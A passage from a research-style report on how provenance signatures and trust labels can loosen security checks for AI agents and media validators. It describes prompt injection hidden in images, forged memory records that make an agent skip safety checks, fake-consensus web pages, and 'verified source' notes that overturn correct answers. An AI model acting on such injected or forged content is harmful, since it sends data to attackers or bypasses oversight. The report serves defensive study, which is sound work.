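In all these cases, a valid signature was a reason to inspect less. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the reverse. Its scheme, decode-time provenance binding, signs a label that marks text as untrusted, so an agent handling the text can't remove the label without detection.

The design is meant for instructions hidden in images, such as a company logo in an email signature. A filter that reads only text finds nothing suspicious in the image. The instruction becomes text only when a tool decodes it, for example by extracting words or metadata from the image. Other agents may then treat that text as ordinary output from another agent.

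The scheme adds a control layer between the agents and their tools. The operator gives this layer a list of decoding tools and a list of critical actions, such as sending email or making payments. The layer marks a tool's output untrusted if the tool is on the decoding list or if any of its inputs were untrusted. It signs its record of the output with a secret key that the agents never see, and keeps a copy. It also records which agents' contexts untrusted text has entered. When an agent attempts a critical action, the layer checks these records and blocks the action if untrusted text is among the action's inputs or has entered the agent's context.

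Yocam and colleagues tested 24 attacks, made by combining three ways of hiding an instruction with eight ways of disguising its wording. Without a defence, all 24 succeeded. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter each let 15 through. The new scheme let none through, because it does not rely on wording to recognise attacks. Creating and checking a label added about 17 millionths of a second to a critical action.

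A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24. The signature mattered only when a label had to pass through a compromised agent to a checker that couldn't access the layer's records. Without a signature, the agent could change "untrusted" to "trusted".

The signature alone was also not enough. In another test, a compromised agent obtained a genuine trusted label by reading a harmless configuration file. It then presented this label with a request, prompted by a hidden instruction, to export secrets. Because the signature was valid, a checker that looked only at the label allowed the export. The full scheme blocked it because the layer had recorded that untrusted text had entered the agent's context.

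The scheme's weak point is the list of decoding tools. When Yocam and colleagues left a decoder off the list, the layer marked its output as trusted and the attack succeeded. The accounting firm's mail tool decodes nothing, so the layer would presumably label a hostile email in plain words as trusted unless the firm added the tool to the list. But when the researchers listed a harmless tool unnecessarily, the layer blocked legitimate work.

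One of Yocam and colleagues' three legitimate tasks was to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. The layer blocked the payment at first because the number came from a decoding tool. They therefore added a promotion step, in which a person or a policy approves one particular value and the layer logs the decision. All three tasks then succeeded, and an attack from the same source still failed. Promotion is itself a small trust shortcut, but it covers a single invoice number instead of everything the tool returns.

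The test was small, with three tasks and 24 attacks, and Yocam and colleagues used one logo and one very small language model. The protection also covers only actions, so a hidden instruction can still distort the summary the user reads. If an agent rewrites the instruction in its own words and passes it on outside the control layer, the layer has no record of it.

### What vendors sign now

Most of what vendors sign is software. OpenAI signs its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android, and npm packages can carry signed build attestations. The text that tools return is usually unsigned, and the MCP specification of July 2026 describes no signature field for tool results. A developer could put a signature in the protocol's custom metadata field, but Model Context Protocol notes that off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognise.

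Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity, but in 2026 the Model Context Protocol's list of open questions still included whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. One idea is to mark tools that return text from outsiders. After such a tool runs, the client would require more approvals for the rest of the session. This mark requires less trust in the server than a read-only mark does, because a malicious server can avoid an approval prompt by falsely calling its tool read-only but gains nothing by falsely warning that its output is unsafe. The server can still omit the warning, so the client has to assume that any tool without one returns unsafe output.

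## Trusted-source labels on retrieved text and stored memory

Much of what an agent reads is stored text, such as documents it searches or notes it keeps between sessions. Software picks the passages that seem relevant and pastes them into the model's input, often with a source label such as "internal", "web" or "high reliability". The label can act as a trust shortcut if it leads a program outside the model to inspect the passage less strictly, or the model itself to stop evaluating what the passage says.

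Attacks on such stores are older than most of these labels. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2025 in which a few passages planted in a document collection led a model to give the attacker's chosen answer.

### When a label loosens the check

AgentKernel, the security layer described earlier, inspects text from low-trust sources more strictly than text from agents with a verified identity. Zou and colleagues call this a "virtuous cycle" because strong identity reduces the work of inspection.

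A looser check is much less dangerous than no check. Let *m* be the miss rate of the strict check, *m*ʟ the miss rate of the loose one, and *c* the share of attacks that carry the trusted label. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − *c*)*m* + *c*·*m*ʟ = *m* + *c*(*m*ʟ − *m*).

If *m* is 5%, *m*ʟ is 15% and half of attacks carry the label, 10% of all attacks get through, compared with the 52.5% calculated earlier for no check on labelled text. The 15% is only an illustration, and an attacker can raise it by rewording a message until it scores just below the looser threshold.

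In AgentKernel, an agent earns the extra trust with a signed card that identifies its developer, code, operator and the setting it runs in, but doesn't describe the message. In the example that motivates the design, an agent reviewing a proposed code change reads an outsider's comment that contains a prompt injection. The agent's summary goes into memory, and another agent later trusts the summary and releases harmful code. The reviewing agent could hold a valid card throughout.

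Zou and colleagues address this by labeling each memory separately. AgentKernel works out which passages support each remembered item and derives the item's label from them, so a summary of the outsider's comment should stay untrusted, whoever wrote the summary. If a whole session took the label of its least trusted source, one visit to a web page would make almost everything in it untrusted. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may blur the boundary between passages so that an item gets too clean a label, and that a wrong label can mislead later stages, although each stage is supposed to recheck what it receives. They argue for the design without testing it against attacks, so they give no miss rate for either kind of error.

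### Hostile text from a trusted origin

Zou and colleagues explain the memory labels with an example session that contains a user's preference, a private email and a web page excerpt. They label the excerpt untrusted but the email trusted. This would be a mistake for the accounting firm, since anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email.

Reputable websites have the same weakness. Suppose the firm labels the help site for its bookkeeping software as reliable, and the site includes a forum. The label then covers a stranger's forum post as well as the manufacturer's manual. An attacker's post there would get the looser check without the attacker having to forge or steal anything.

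*Prismata* (2026) deals with this by labelling parts of a page instead of the whole site. A model marks each element that comes from a member of the public, a hosted third party or an outside embed, and treats the rest as the developer's own. On the pages studied, only 1,086 of 90,408 untrusted paths through the page structure (1.2%) contained something an agent could click or fill in. An agent that only needs to operate a site could therefore usually skip the untrusted parts. This is less helpful if the user wants a summary of customer reviews, because the reviews are untrusted text that the agent has to read.

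*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) likewise treats any field that users can edit as untrusted, whatever the site. A language model finds those fields using only the page's structure, with placeholders in place of the text, so an instruction hidden in the text can't make the model label it as safe.

Sometimes the looser check is a sentence in a monitor's instructions. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a language model that looks for prompt injections by following written rules. Under one rule, content counts as benign if it comes from the source named in the user's task. For example, if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection.

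The rule has a sensible purpose, because users often want an agent to act on a colleague's message, and a monitor that flagged every request would block ordinary work. But it treats permission to read a message as permission to do what the message asks, and it also exempts anyone who takes over Alice's account and probably anyone whose text she forwards.

### Forged entries in an agent's memory

An agent has good reason to trust its own notes. If it recorded yesterday that a batch of data had passed validation, checking it again wastes time. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this trust. The attack assumes write access to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plug-in or a store that several users share. The attacker adds forged records of completed safety checks, names the agent as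 their source, and then adds more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

AgentKernel marks remembered text as data that the model must not follow as instructions. That rule alone would not stop this attack, because the forged records contain no instructions. They list the check as complete, so the agent skips it.

Karamchandani and colleagues also built a five-layer filter. One layer gives each entry a suspicion score based on its declared source. Entries from the system or the agent get 0, those from tools and outside sources get 0.4, and those from unknown sources get 1. The next layer rejects entries that score above a threshold. The declared source of the forged records is the agent, so they score 0 and pass.

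The last layer also reads any entry that looks like a record of reasoning, whatever its label. Without this inspection, the agent's label would be a trust shortcut. Among other things, the layer checks whether the entry cites more past runs than the memory contains or claims an implausibly perfect record.

In 50 trials on an agent that imports medical records, the attack always succeeded without a defence and never succeeded against the full filter. The success rate returned to 100% when the researchers removed the filter's last layer, but stayed at zero when they removed the layer that scores sources. So the source label contributed nothing against this attack, though it would still catch a careless attacker who left the source blank. The full filter also reduced the success rate from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to zero on a shopping agent.

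The content check searches for wording that Karamchandani and colleagues derived partly from their own attack templates. It rejected none of 326 legitimate entries, but it gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased around them.

A memory system could prevent this forgery by recording which program wrote each entry instead of letting the writer declare it. That would not be enough if the agent had read a hostile web page and then written a poisoned note itself, because the label would correctly name the agent as the writer. In that case the note needs to inherit the web page's label, as AgentKernel proposes.

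### Swapping the labels on fixed evidence

Labels can also influence the model that reads them. Lee and colleagues suspected that "trusted" labels on tools had misled their agent, but the difference they measured was too small to confirm this. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran a more direct test, called TRUSTSWAP, in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*.

Researchers gave fact-checking models 1,584 claims, each with several pieces of evidence. Each piece had a source name and a reliability label of high, medium, low or unknown. The model classified the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. It also reported its confidence and whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels, left the text and source names unchanged, and ran the models again. They had set the models to give the same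 answer to identical input, so any difference came from the labels.

Su and colleagues argue that labels should affect confidence and the decision to search, while the verdict should depend on the evidence. Confidence and search moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts changed too. Su and colleagues counted verdict changes in cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. The rates below come from their main test of 984 real-world claims.

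| Model | Verdicts changed before their training | Verdicts changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Veri-R1, a fact-checker trained by others | – | 20.3% |

Across all datasets and prompts, the rate was 4–23% for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, all of which are small models. Veri-R1 ran with an unfamiliar prompt, which may have made it less stable than usual.

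Most of the changes were to or from "insufficient evidence", which a cautious fact-checker might defend. But between 13% and 40% of the changes in the main test were complete reversals. One involved the claim that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising the label on a Facebook source from low to high changed the trained 4B model's verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times. The second verdict was correct, but the text that justified it was present both times.

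### Training and prompting against the habit

The "after" column in the table shows the effect of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the rewarded ones. Su and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, correct formatting and good citations. Reliability labels were not part of the reward, but verdict changes still became more common in the 8B model in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. Its accuracy in the main test fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. In the 4B model, the effect was small and inconsistent.

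One possible cause is that "refutes" was the correct verdict for every training claim with a low-reliability source, so using the label could make the model more accurate in training. But that should have produced more reversals, and in the main test reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident cases. The whole increase in verdict changes came from switches to or from "insufficient evidence", which doubled.

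Su and colleagues also tried stating the rule in the prompt. This made verdict changes more common in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the rate for the trained 4B model rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. However, the prompt also advised the model to ask for more evidence rather than commit to a verdict when it had only low-trust sources. Nearly all of the changes in the 20.0% involved "insufficient evidence". Reversals made up only 1.4 points, compared with about 2 points under the plain prompt. This prompt failed, but its failure is weak evidence about whether a prompt without that advice would work.

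Su and colleagues propose a fix that shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and rewards it for giving the same verdict both times. In the 4B model, this reduced verdict changes by 7–35% in four of the six settings without hurting accuracy. In the main test, the rate of verdict changes fell from 8.9% to 7.8%. Reversals were as frequent as before, and the claims whose verdicts had changed in nearly every run still changed. In the 8B model, the fix had no detectable effect on total verdict changes and slightly increased reversals. Su and colleagues suggest longer training, or a design that withholds the labels from the part of the system that decides the verdict.

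### A note that calls its source verified

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested larger models, including three commercial ones. The models answered trivia questions, then answered them again with a one-line note attributing a different answer to "the verified source". The note gave no name, quotation or evidence. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

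They also compared the note with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The last two columns of this table come from a separate set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Correct answers overturned by the note | Rise in wrong answers, verified source (points) | Rise in wrong answers, expert user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 | 20.8 |
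| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Kumar and Chopra also varied the note's wording in the five models with downloadable weights, keeping the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and "verified source" overturned the most, so the claim of authority mattered as well as the presence of a note.

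AI companies train models not to agree with users just to please them, and GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 barely changed their answers when the user was wrong. The models did not show the same resistance when a source was wrong. In three of the open models, Kumar and Chopra found one pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user. Suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with the false note by 64–78 points, while suppressing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11 points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right.

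Gemini-3.1-Pro is an important exception because it shows that a capable model need not defer to such a note. However, its 0.6% figure excludes nearly a quarter of its replies, from which the researchers could not extract an answer. The questions were also trivia that the model had already answered correctly, so it could check the note against its own knowledge. An agent looking up a client's invoice usually has no such knowledge to check against.

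### Tool results and plain text

If a model trusts whatever a tool call returns, the tool-result format may itself act as a trusted-source label. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) begins with an agent that guesses which plan a customer is on and saves the guess. Days later, the memory tool returns the guess with a record number and a timestamp, and it looks like a fact the agent had checked.

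Bronder tested a simplified version on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the conversation contained a false code. The table shows how often the model gave the false code.

| Where the false code appeared | First study | Replication | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
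| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| Plain text announced as a record | – | – | 60 of 60 |

The first two studies seem to show that tool results carry special authority, but the third does not support this. In that study, the model was told in advance to inspect both a tool result and a plain-text record. Plain text was at least as persuasive once the task presented it as a record, and Bronder's planned test found no advantage for tool results. This result doesn't prove that the two forms are equal, because plain text reached the maximum score and tool results could not have scored higher.

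When the record was marked "unchecked", the model adopted the false code about as often as before, but it used a correct record in only 3 of 12 cases, down from 11 of 12. The label was added along with nine other new fields, so the drop may have another cause. The study covers one model and one artificial task. The model also had no evidence that the code was false, so giving that code may have been a reasonable way to follow instructions.

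### Authority that web pages give themselves

A search agent on the open web often has no reliability labels and has to judge sources by their addresses, titles and apparent credentials, which an attacker can invent. Chen and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by asking 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question had one clean version and six manipulated ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. In the manipulated versions, they replaced up to three search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service.

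Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. A single page that posed as an institution succeeded in 14.2%, three seemingly independent pages that agreed with each other in 24.8%, and a fake authority backed by two pages that cited it in 37.2%. The last three attacks contain no instruction for an injection filter to catch.

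Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had ignored the "verified source" note, recommended the attacker's product in 21.2% of manipulated cases and in about half of those with three fake pages. The two studies differ in many ways, but a model that resists an explicit label may not resist an implied one.

The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 39% of the time with one apparently independent page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made little difference. A defensive prompt that told the agent to examine and compare its sources reduced the success rate on all three models tested, but attacks still succeeded 6% to 25% of the time.

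Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages would reach the search results, so these rates overstate the risk from attackers who can't get their pages there. Distrust can also lead agents to reject genuine products. In a small additional test, agents had to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fake add-ons, but it also rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in 8 of 10 cases without an attack. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake add-on in all 10 cases with an attack.

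### What a reliability label can properly decide

A reader who can't check a claim has to rely partly on the source's record, so these results do not mean that models should ignore where a text comes from. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name. One model's credibility ratings for eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though the true figure is very uncertain with so few outlets. Liao and Cao consider this prior belief about outlets mostly warranted, despite errors such as overrating the Daily Mail.

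They also found that the outlet's identity counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence in the article. The outlet's name is relevant to the question they asked, which was whether this was a credible news *source*, so the ratio is less alarming than it sounds. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. Su and colleagues asked for the label to be used for confidence but not for the verdict, which may be harder for a model than ignoring the label completely.

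Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and the only source retrieved supports it. If the source is labeled high-reliability and such sources are right 95% of the time, the claim is now 95% likely to be true. If the label is low-reliability and such sources are right 60% of the time, the figure is 60%. Downgrading the label should therefore lower the model's confidence and may justify searching further or abstaining, but it can't justify reversing the answer as long as the source is right more often than not.

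When sources conflict, however, exchanging their labels can justify reversing the verdict. If the 95% source supports the claim and the 60% source denies it, the odds in favour are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60), or about 12.7 to 1. With the labels exchanged, the odds are about 12.7 to 1 against. So the rule that labels should never affect the verdict is too strict for judging whether the claim is true, though it makes more sense for judging only the content of the evidence. This objection doesn't justify most of the reversals that Su and colleagues found. For the trained 4B model, 74% of them occurred where the swap had lowered the labels of all the high-reliability sources together.

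The same arithmetic explains why fake consensus is effective. If three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time agree on a claim, the claim is 77% likely to be true. If one author wrote all three pages, the claim is no more likely than it would be with one page, or 60%. A label that recorded common ownership would be more useful here than one that rated each page separately.

Reliability ratings also describe what a source normally publishes, so they are weak evidence about a stranger's comment on its website. They measure whether statements are true, not whether a text contains instructions meant to redirect an agent. An agent can reasonably use a label to decide how confident to be in an answer, which of two conflicting reports to prefer, whether to look for more evidence, and whether to send suspicious material for stricter inspection. A label should not exempt a text from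 the check for prompt injection, count as proof that a safety check has taken place, or authorise an action. Code outside the model can enforce those limits even when the model misreads the label.

A supplier's good record gives the accounting firm reason to believe the delivery date on an invoice, but not to send the client's ledger to a destination named in the invoice. If the invoice gives new bank details, the agent should confirm them through a separate channel, however the invoice is labelled. Models may be willing to make such checks when they can. When Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a free lookup tool that always returned the correct code, the model used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted any of the 96 false codes, though few real checks are both free and always right.

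## Images and video with signed provenance records

Photographs, video and audio can carry a signed record of the file's origin and edits. This is a much stronger credential than the source label on a web page or a stored note, which is usually just a tag. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials.

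Suppose the accounting firm's clients send photographs of receipts, and its agent runs each one through a detector for AI-made images before booking the expense. The detector is slow and sometimes rejects genuine photographs. If the firm let any photograph with a valid signed record from a camera skip the detector, that would be a trust shortcut.

### What a valid record establishes

An explainer by C2PA (2025) describes three parts of a provenance record. The assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera created it or someone edited it. The claim connects these statements to the signer, and a digital signature makes any later change to the record detectable. Every record must include a list of actions and a hard binding, which ties the record to the file and is usually a hash of its contents. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new record that refers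 to earlier versions, building up a history of the file.

A validator is a program that checks these records. It keeps a trust list of organisations whose certificates it accepts. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, defines three levels:

- A well-formed record follows the standard's rules on format and contents.
- A valid record also has an intact signature from within the certificate's lifetime, and the validator has not found that the issuer revoked the certificate.
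- A trusted record also has a certificate that leads back to an issuer on the trust list.

Anyone can make a valid record with a certificate they issued to themselves, so an exemption should require a trusted record. As with any attestation, even a trusted record doesn't establish whether the signer's statements are true, as C2PA says explicitly. A picture can also mislead when those statements are true, since a genuine camera will sign a photograph of a forged receipt.

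A missing record is weak evidence too. Taking a screenshot drops the record, some social media sites strip it from uploads, and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard does not protect the record from removal.

### A verification flow that stops at the record

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, examines how to combine signed records with two other kinds of evidence. The first is an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound that a matching detector can often still read after someone compresses or crops the file. In Microsoft's design, the watermark contains an ID that leads to a stored copy of the signed record. The second is a fingerprint, a short code computed from a picture's general appearance, so that similar pictures produce matching codes.

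The checker first reads the record attached to the file. If the signature is valid, the signer is on the trust list and the hash matches, the checker passes the file without checking the watermark or fingerprint. If the record is missing or fails, the checker looks for a watermark, retrieves the stored record and compares its hash with the file's. It checks the fingerprint last, which can produce only a possible match for a person to review.

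Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from the three checks. They rated 20 as high confidence, meaning that the file is the one that was signed and its record is unchanged.

| Attached record | Combinations listed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22 | 2 |
| Present, but its hash doesn't match the file | 22 | 2 |
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |

In the four high-confidence cases without a matching record attached, the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches. In the other 16, the attached record is enough for a high-confidence result, whatever the other checks would show. In two of those 16, the fingerprint leads to a stored record with a different hash, and the file still passes.

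The checks have three, five and five possible results, which would make 75 combinations if all could occur together. The list omits 15, including every case in which a file has a matching record and a watermark that leads to a different file's record. This could happen if someone edited an AI-made picture and signed the result as their own work. Young and colleagues describe their list as illustrative, not exhaustive, so the omission isn't an error, but it leaves out the cases in which stopping early matters most.

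It makes sense to check the record first because a hash comparison is exact, whereas watermark detection is probabilistic and can't show that a file is an exact copy. But a valid result from one check doesn't make the other redundant, since the record shows what the signer stated about the file and a watermark can show that a particular AI system produced the picture.

### When stopping is justified

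Young and colleagues built their list around media that a company generates and signs in its own secure data centre, with databases that link the record, watermark and fingerprint. The same company also adds the watermark, writes the record and protects the key. When Microsoft is the signer, Young and colleagues conclude that the statements in the record are accurate as well as unaltered. Checking the watermark would add little here, because the record would normally show that AI made the picture.

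They don't extend this conclusion to records made on a user's own device. The owner of a PC usually has full control over it and can change the program that writes the record. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key but does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are easier to secure because they can detect tampering with the operating system and report whether the signing program is unmodified. Young and colleagues consider high confidence infeasible for conventional offline cameras without a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that runs code separately from the rest of the device.

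The decision to stop therefore depends on who signed the file and where, but a valid record from a weakly protected device would pass the same checks as one from a data centre. C2PA now has security levels for signing certificates, which validators can use to distinguish the two. Young and colleagues recommend that validators still show records from offline devices, but discourage people from relying on them too much when the security level is low. An operator who wants to skip later checks could require a high level. For the accounting firm, this would exclude many clients' cameras and lose much of the saving.

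### Valid records on AI-made pictures

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) created the conflict missing from Microsoft's list. They generated 500 pictures with an AI model and watermarked them with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. They then attached one of two records to each picture. The honest record identified the picture as AI-generated. The misleading one described only an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin.

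Both signatures were valid. The researchers submitted a picture with each record to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. It labelled the picture AI-generated with the honest record and human-edited with the misleading one. It did not check for the watermark, and its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer.

The researchers proposed checking both the watermark and the provenance record, and flagging any picture that has an AI watermark but a record that doesn't disclose the use of AI. They also created 1,500 more contradictory cases by compressing watermarked pictures, cropping them or putting them through a simulated screenshot before attaching the misleading record.

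| Signed record | Watermark | Images | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | 500 |
| None | Present | 500 | 500 |
| States AI origin | Present | 500 | 500 |
| Omits AI origin | Present | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The researchers controlled both signals, which makes the perfect score on all 3,500 images less surprising. The main uncertainty was whether the detector would still find the watermark after the changes. The detector required 75% of the watermark's 256 bits to be correct, and even the most damaged image retained about 90%. An unmarked image would match about 50% by chance, and if the bits are independent, the 75% threshold is eight standard deviations above that.

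Nemecek and colleagues tested only one watermark, which they chose for its robustness. They included no camera photographs with valid records, so they didn't measure how often the combined check would wrongly flag one. The certificate was self-signed, so the records were valid but not trusted. Microsoft's flow requires a signer on the trust list, so it would have continued checking after reading these records. Nemecek and colleagues argue that someone could get a trusted record with the same omission by lightly editing an AI-made picture in an approved program, but they didn't demonstrate this. They also didn't test any platform's moderation system.

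According to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. The misleading record might still have broken another rule. Version 2.3 requires validators to confirm that an ordinary record includes a statement that the file was created or opened, and the misleading record listed only an edit. Even if validators enforced this rule, a dishonest signer could satisfy it by adding the missing statement.

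### What checking both signals would catch

The combined check works only if a fake has a watermark that the checker can read. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. If forgers chose a generator at random, the combined check would miss most fakes with valid records. Forgers who know about the check can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, or try to remove the watermark from a fake. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove it. The combined check is therefore most useful against people who don't know about the watermark or don't bother to remove it.

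Platforms also need access to the detectors, but watermark owners often restrict it because an attacker who can query a detector repeatedly may learn how to defeat it. A platform might therefore have to ask several AI companies to check each picture, which would use up some of the time the record was supposed to save.

A conflict between the provenance record and the watermark doesn't prove fraud either. An attacker who learns to forge a watermark could add one to a genuine news photograph, and an automatic rule would then reject the photograph despite its accurate record. Young and colleagues describe a simpler way to discredit a genuine photograph: make a trivial edit with an AI tool. The new record correctly states that AI modified the picture, but the picture may then be carelessly labelled "AI-generated". They recommend showing people where the edits are and, if possible, the original.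 A conflict between record and watermark is therefore a better reason for closer inspection than for automatic rejection.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign images it had not taken, including an AI-made one. The records passed validation because the signature came from a Nikon camera. The camera evidently did not check that every image it signed came from its own sensor. This is a more serious failure than signing a photograph of a forged receipt, because the record falsely states that the camera took the image.

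Nikon suspended its signing service, which stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon's online service would delete the certificate the next time a photographer connected the camera to it, so anyone who wanted to keep signing only had to stay offline.

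Nikon also revoked certificates. PetaPixel found that online validators still accepted images from the affected cameras, even though C2PA's software included code to check for revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other validation sites still accepted the falsified images.

The problem persisted into 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined an AI-made image that a Nikon camera had signed. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The exact delay is unclear because the researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and their check to more than six months later, but their summary is dated April 23, 2026, and PetaPixel was already writing about revoked certificates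 in September 2025.

### Why validators can skip the revocation check

Version 2.3 gives a validator two main ways to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. The signing software can query the issuer at the time of signing and store the signed response in the file. Otherwise, the validator can query the issuer online when it checks the file. The standard makes the online query optional because it could reveal to an observer which file someone is checking.

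A validator that skips the query about whether a certificate has been revoked must note the omission, but the record can still count as valid. The same is true if the validator sends the query and gets no reply. The standard rejects a certificate that the validator finds to be revoked, but not one whose status is unknown. Claude Code, by contrast, denies an action when its classifier returns no verdict.

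The stored answer has a different weakness, because it gives the certificate's status at the time of signing. If that status was good and a trusted timestamp confirms the date, the validator may accept the answer without checking again. This rule prevents the revocation of a camera's certificate from casting doubt on every genuine photograph the camera had signed. But if someone misuses a camera for two months before the issuer revokes its certificate, forgeries from those months can carry genuine answers that the certificate was good. A validator that relies on those answers will still accept the forgeries after the revocation.

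Golaszewski and colleagues want revocation checks to be mandatory. They suggest that validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, so that nobody can tell which file a validator is checking. Under the standard, signing software is not supposed to use such lists because they can be large and slow to download. That concern is reasonable for a camera or phone, but less so for a platform that checks millions of files and could presumably download each list once a day.

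### Other weaknesses in the standard

The April 2026 study found several other problems. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the standard, several validators and C2PA's product certification programme. They call their work the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, although one of them, Neal Krawetz, had already published criticism of C2PA.

C2PA's timestamps are supposed to show when someone signed a file. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will display the new date without a warning. A misleading date can matter as much as a misleading picture, for example when an old photograph of a disaster circulates as news.

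The standard allows signers to exclude parts of a file from the hash so that, for instance, a photographer can later remove a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the location in an excluded part. The researchers changed the location, and a certified validator displayed the false one without detecting the change. If the accounting firm used a photograph's location to confirm that an employee had travelled, a valid record would not protect the firm from a false location.

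Valid records can also stop validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Signers can avoid some of them by using a trusted timestamp, which can keep a record valid after its certificate expires, according to C2PA's explainer.

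The researchers measured C2PA against five security goals. C2PA claims only two of them: detecting changes to the record, and detecting changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The other three are that signers and validators agree on the time of signing, that validators agree with each other, and that the hash protects the entire file. The researchers argue that making revocation checks optional undermines all five goals, including the two C2PA claims, because someone with a compromised key can sign whatever they like. They conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

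### C2PA's position and later changes

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the April study, but it had already responded to similar criticism in its September 2025 explainer. It said that web browsers and PDF documents have relied on certificates for decades, and that its certification programme holds products and certificate issuers to defined requirements. Makers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products conform.

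Golaszewski and colleagues are more critical of the programme, saying that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examines the product's functions or source code. Both accounts can be true, since a company can submit evidence that nobody tests independently. The contradictory results for the Nikon image suggest that certification has not yet made validators consistent.

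The researchers say that version 2.3 of the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Validators can also be faulty. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an August advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how widely available Content Credentials software checked certificates. The flaw affected versions of the main library before 0.90.6 and could let an attacker bypass a security feature. It may not have involved revocation.

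### Whether platforms skip AI detection

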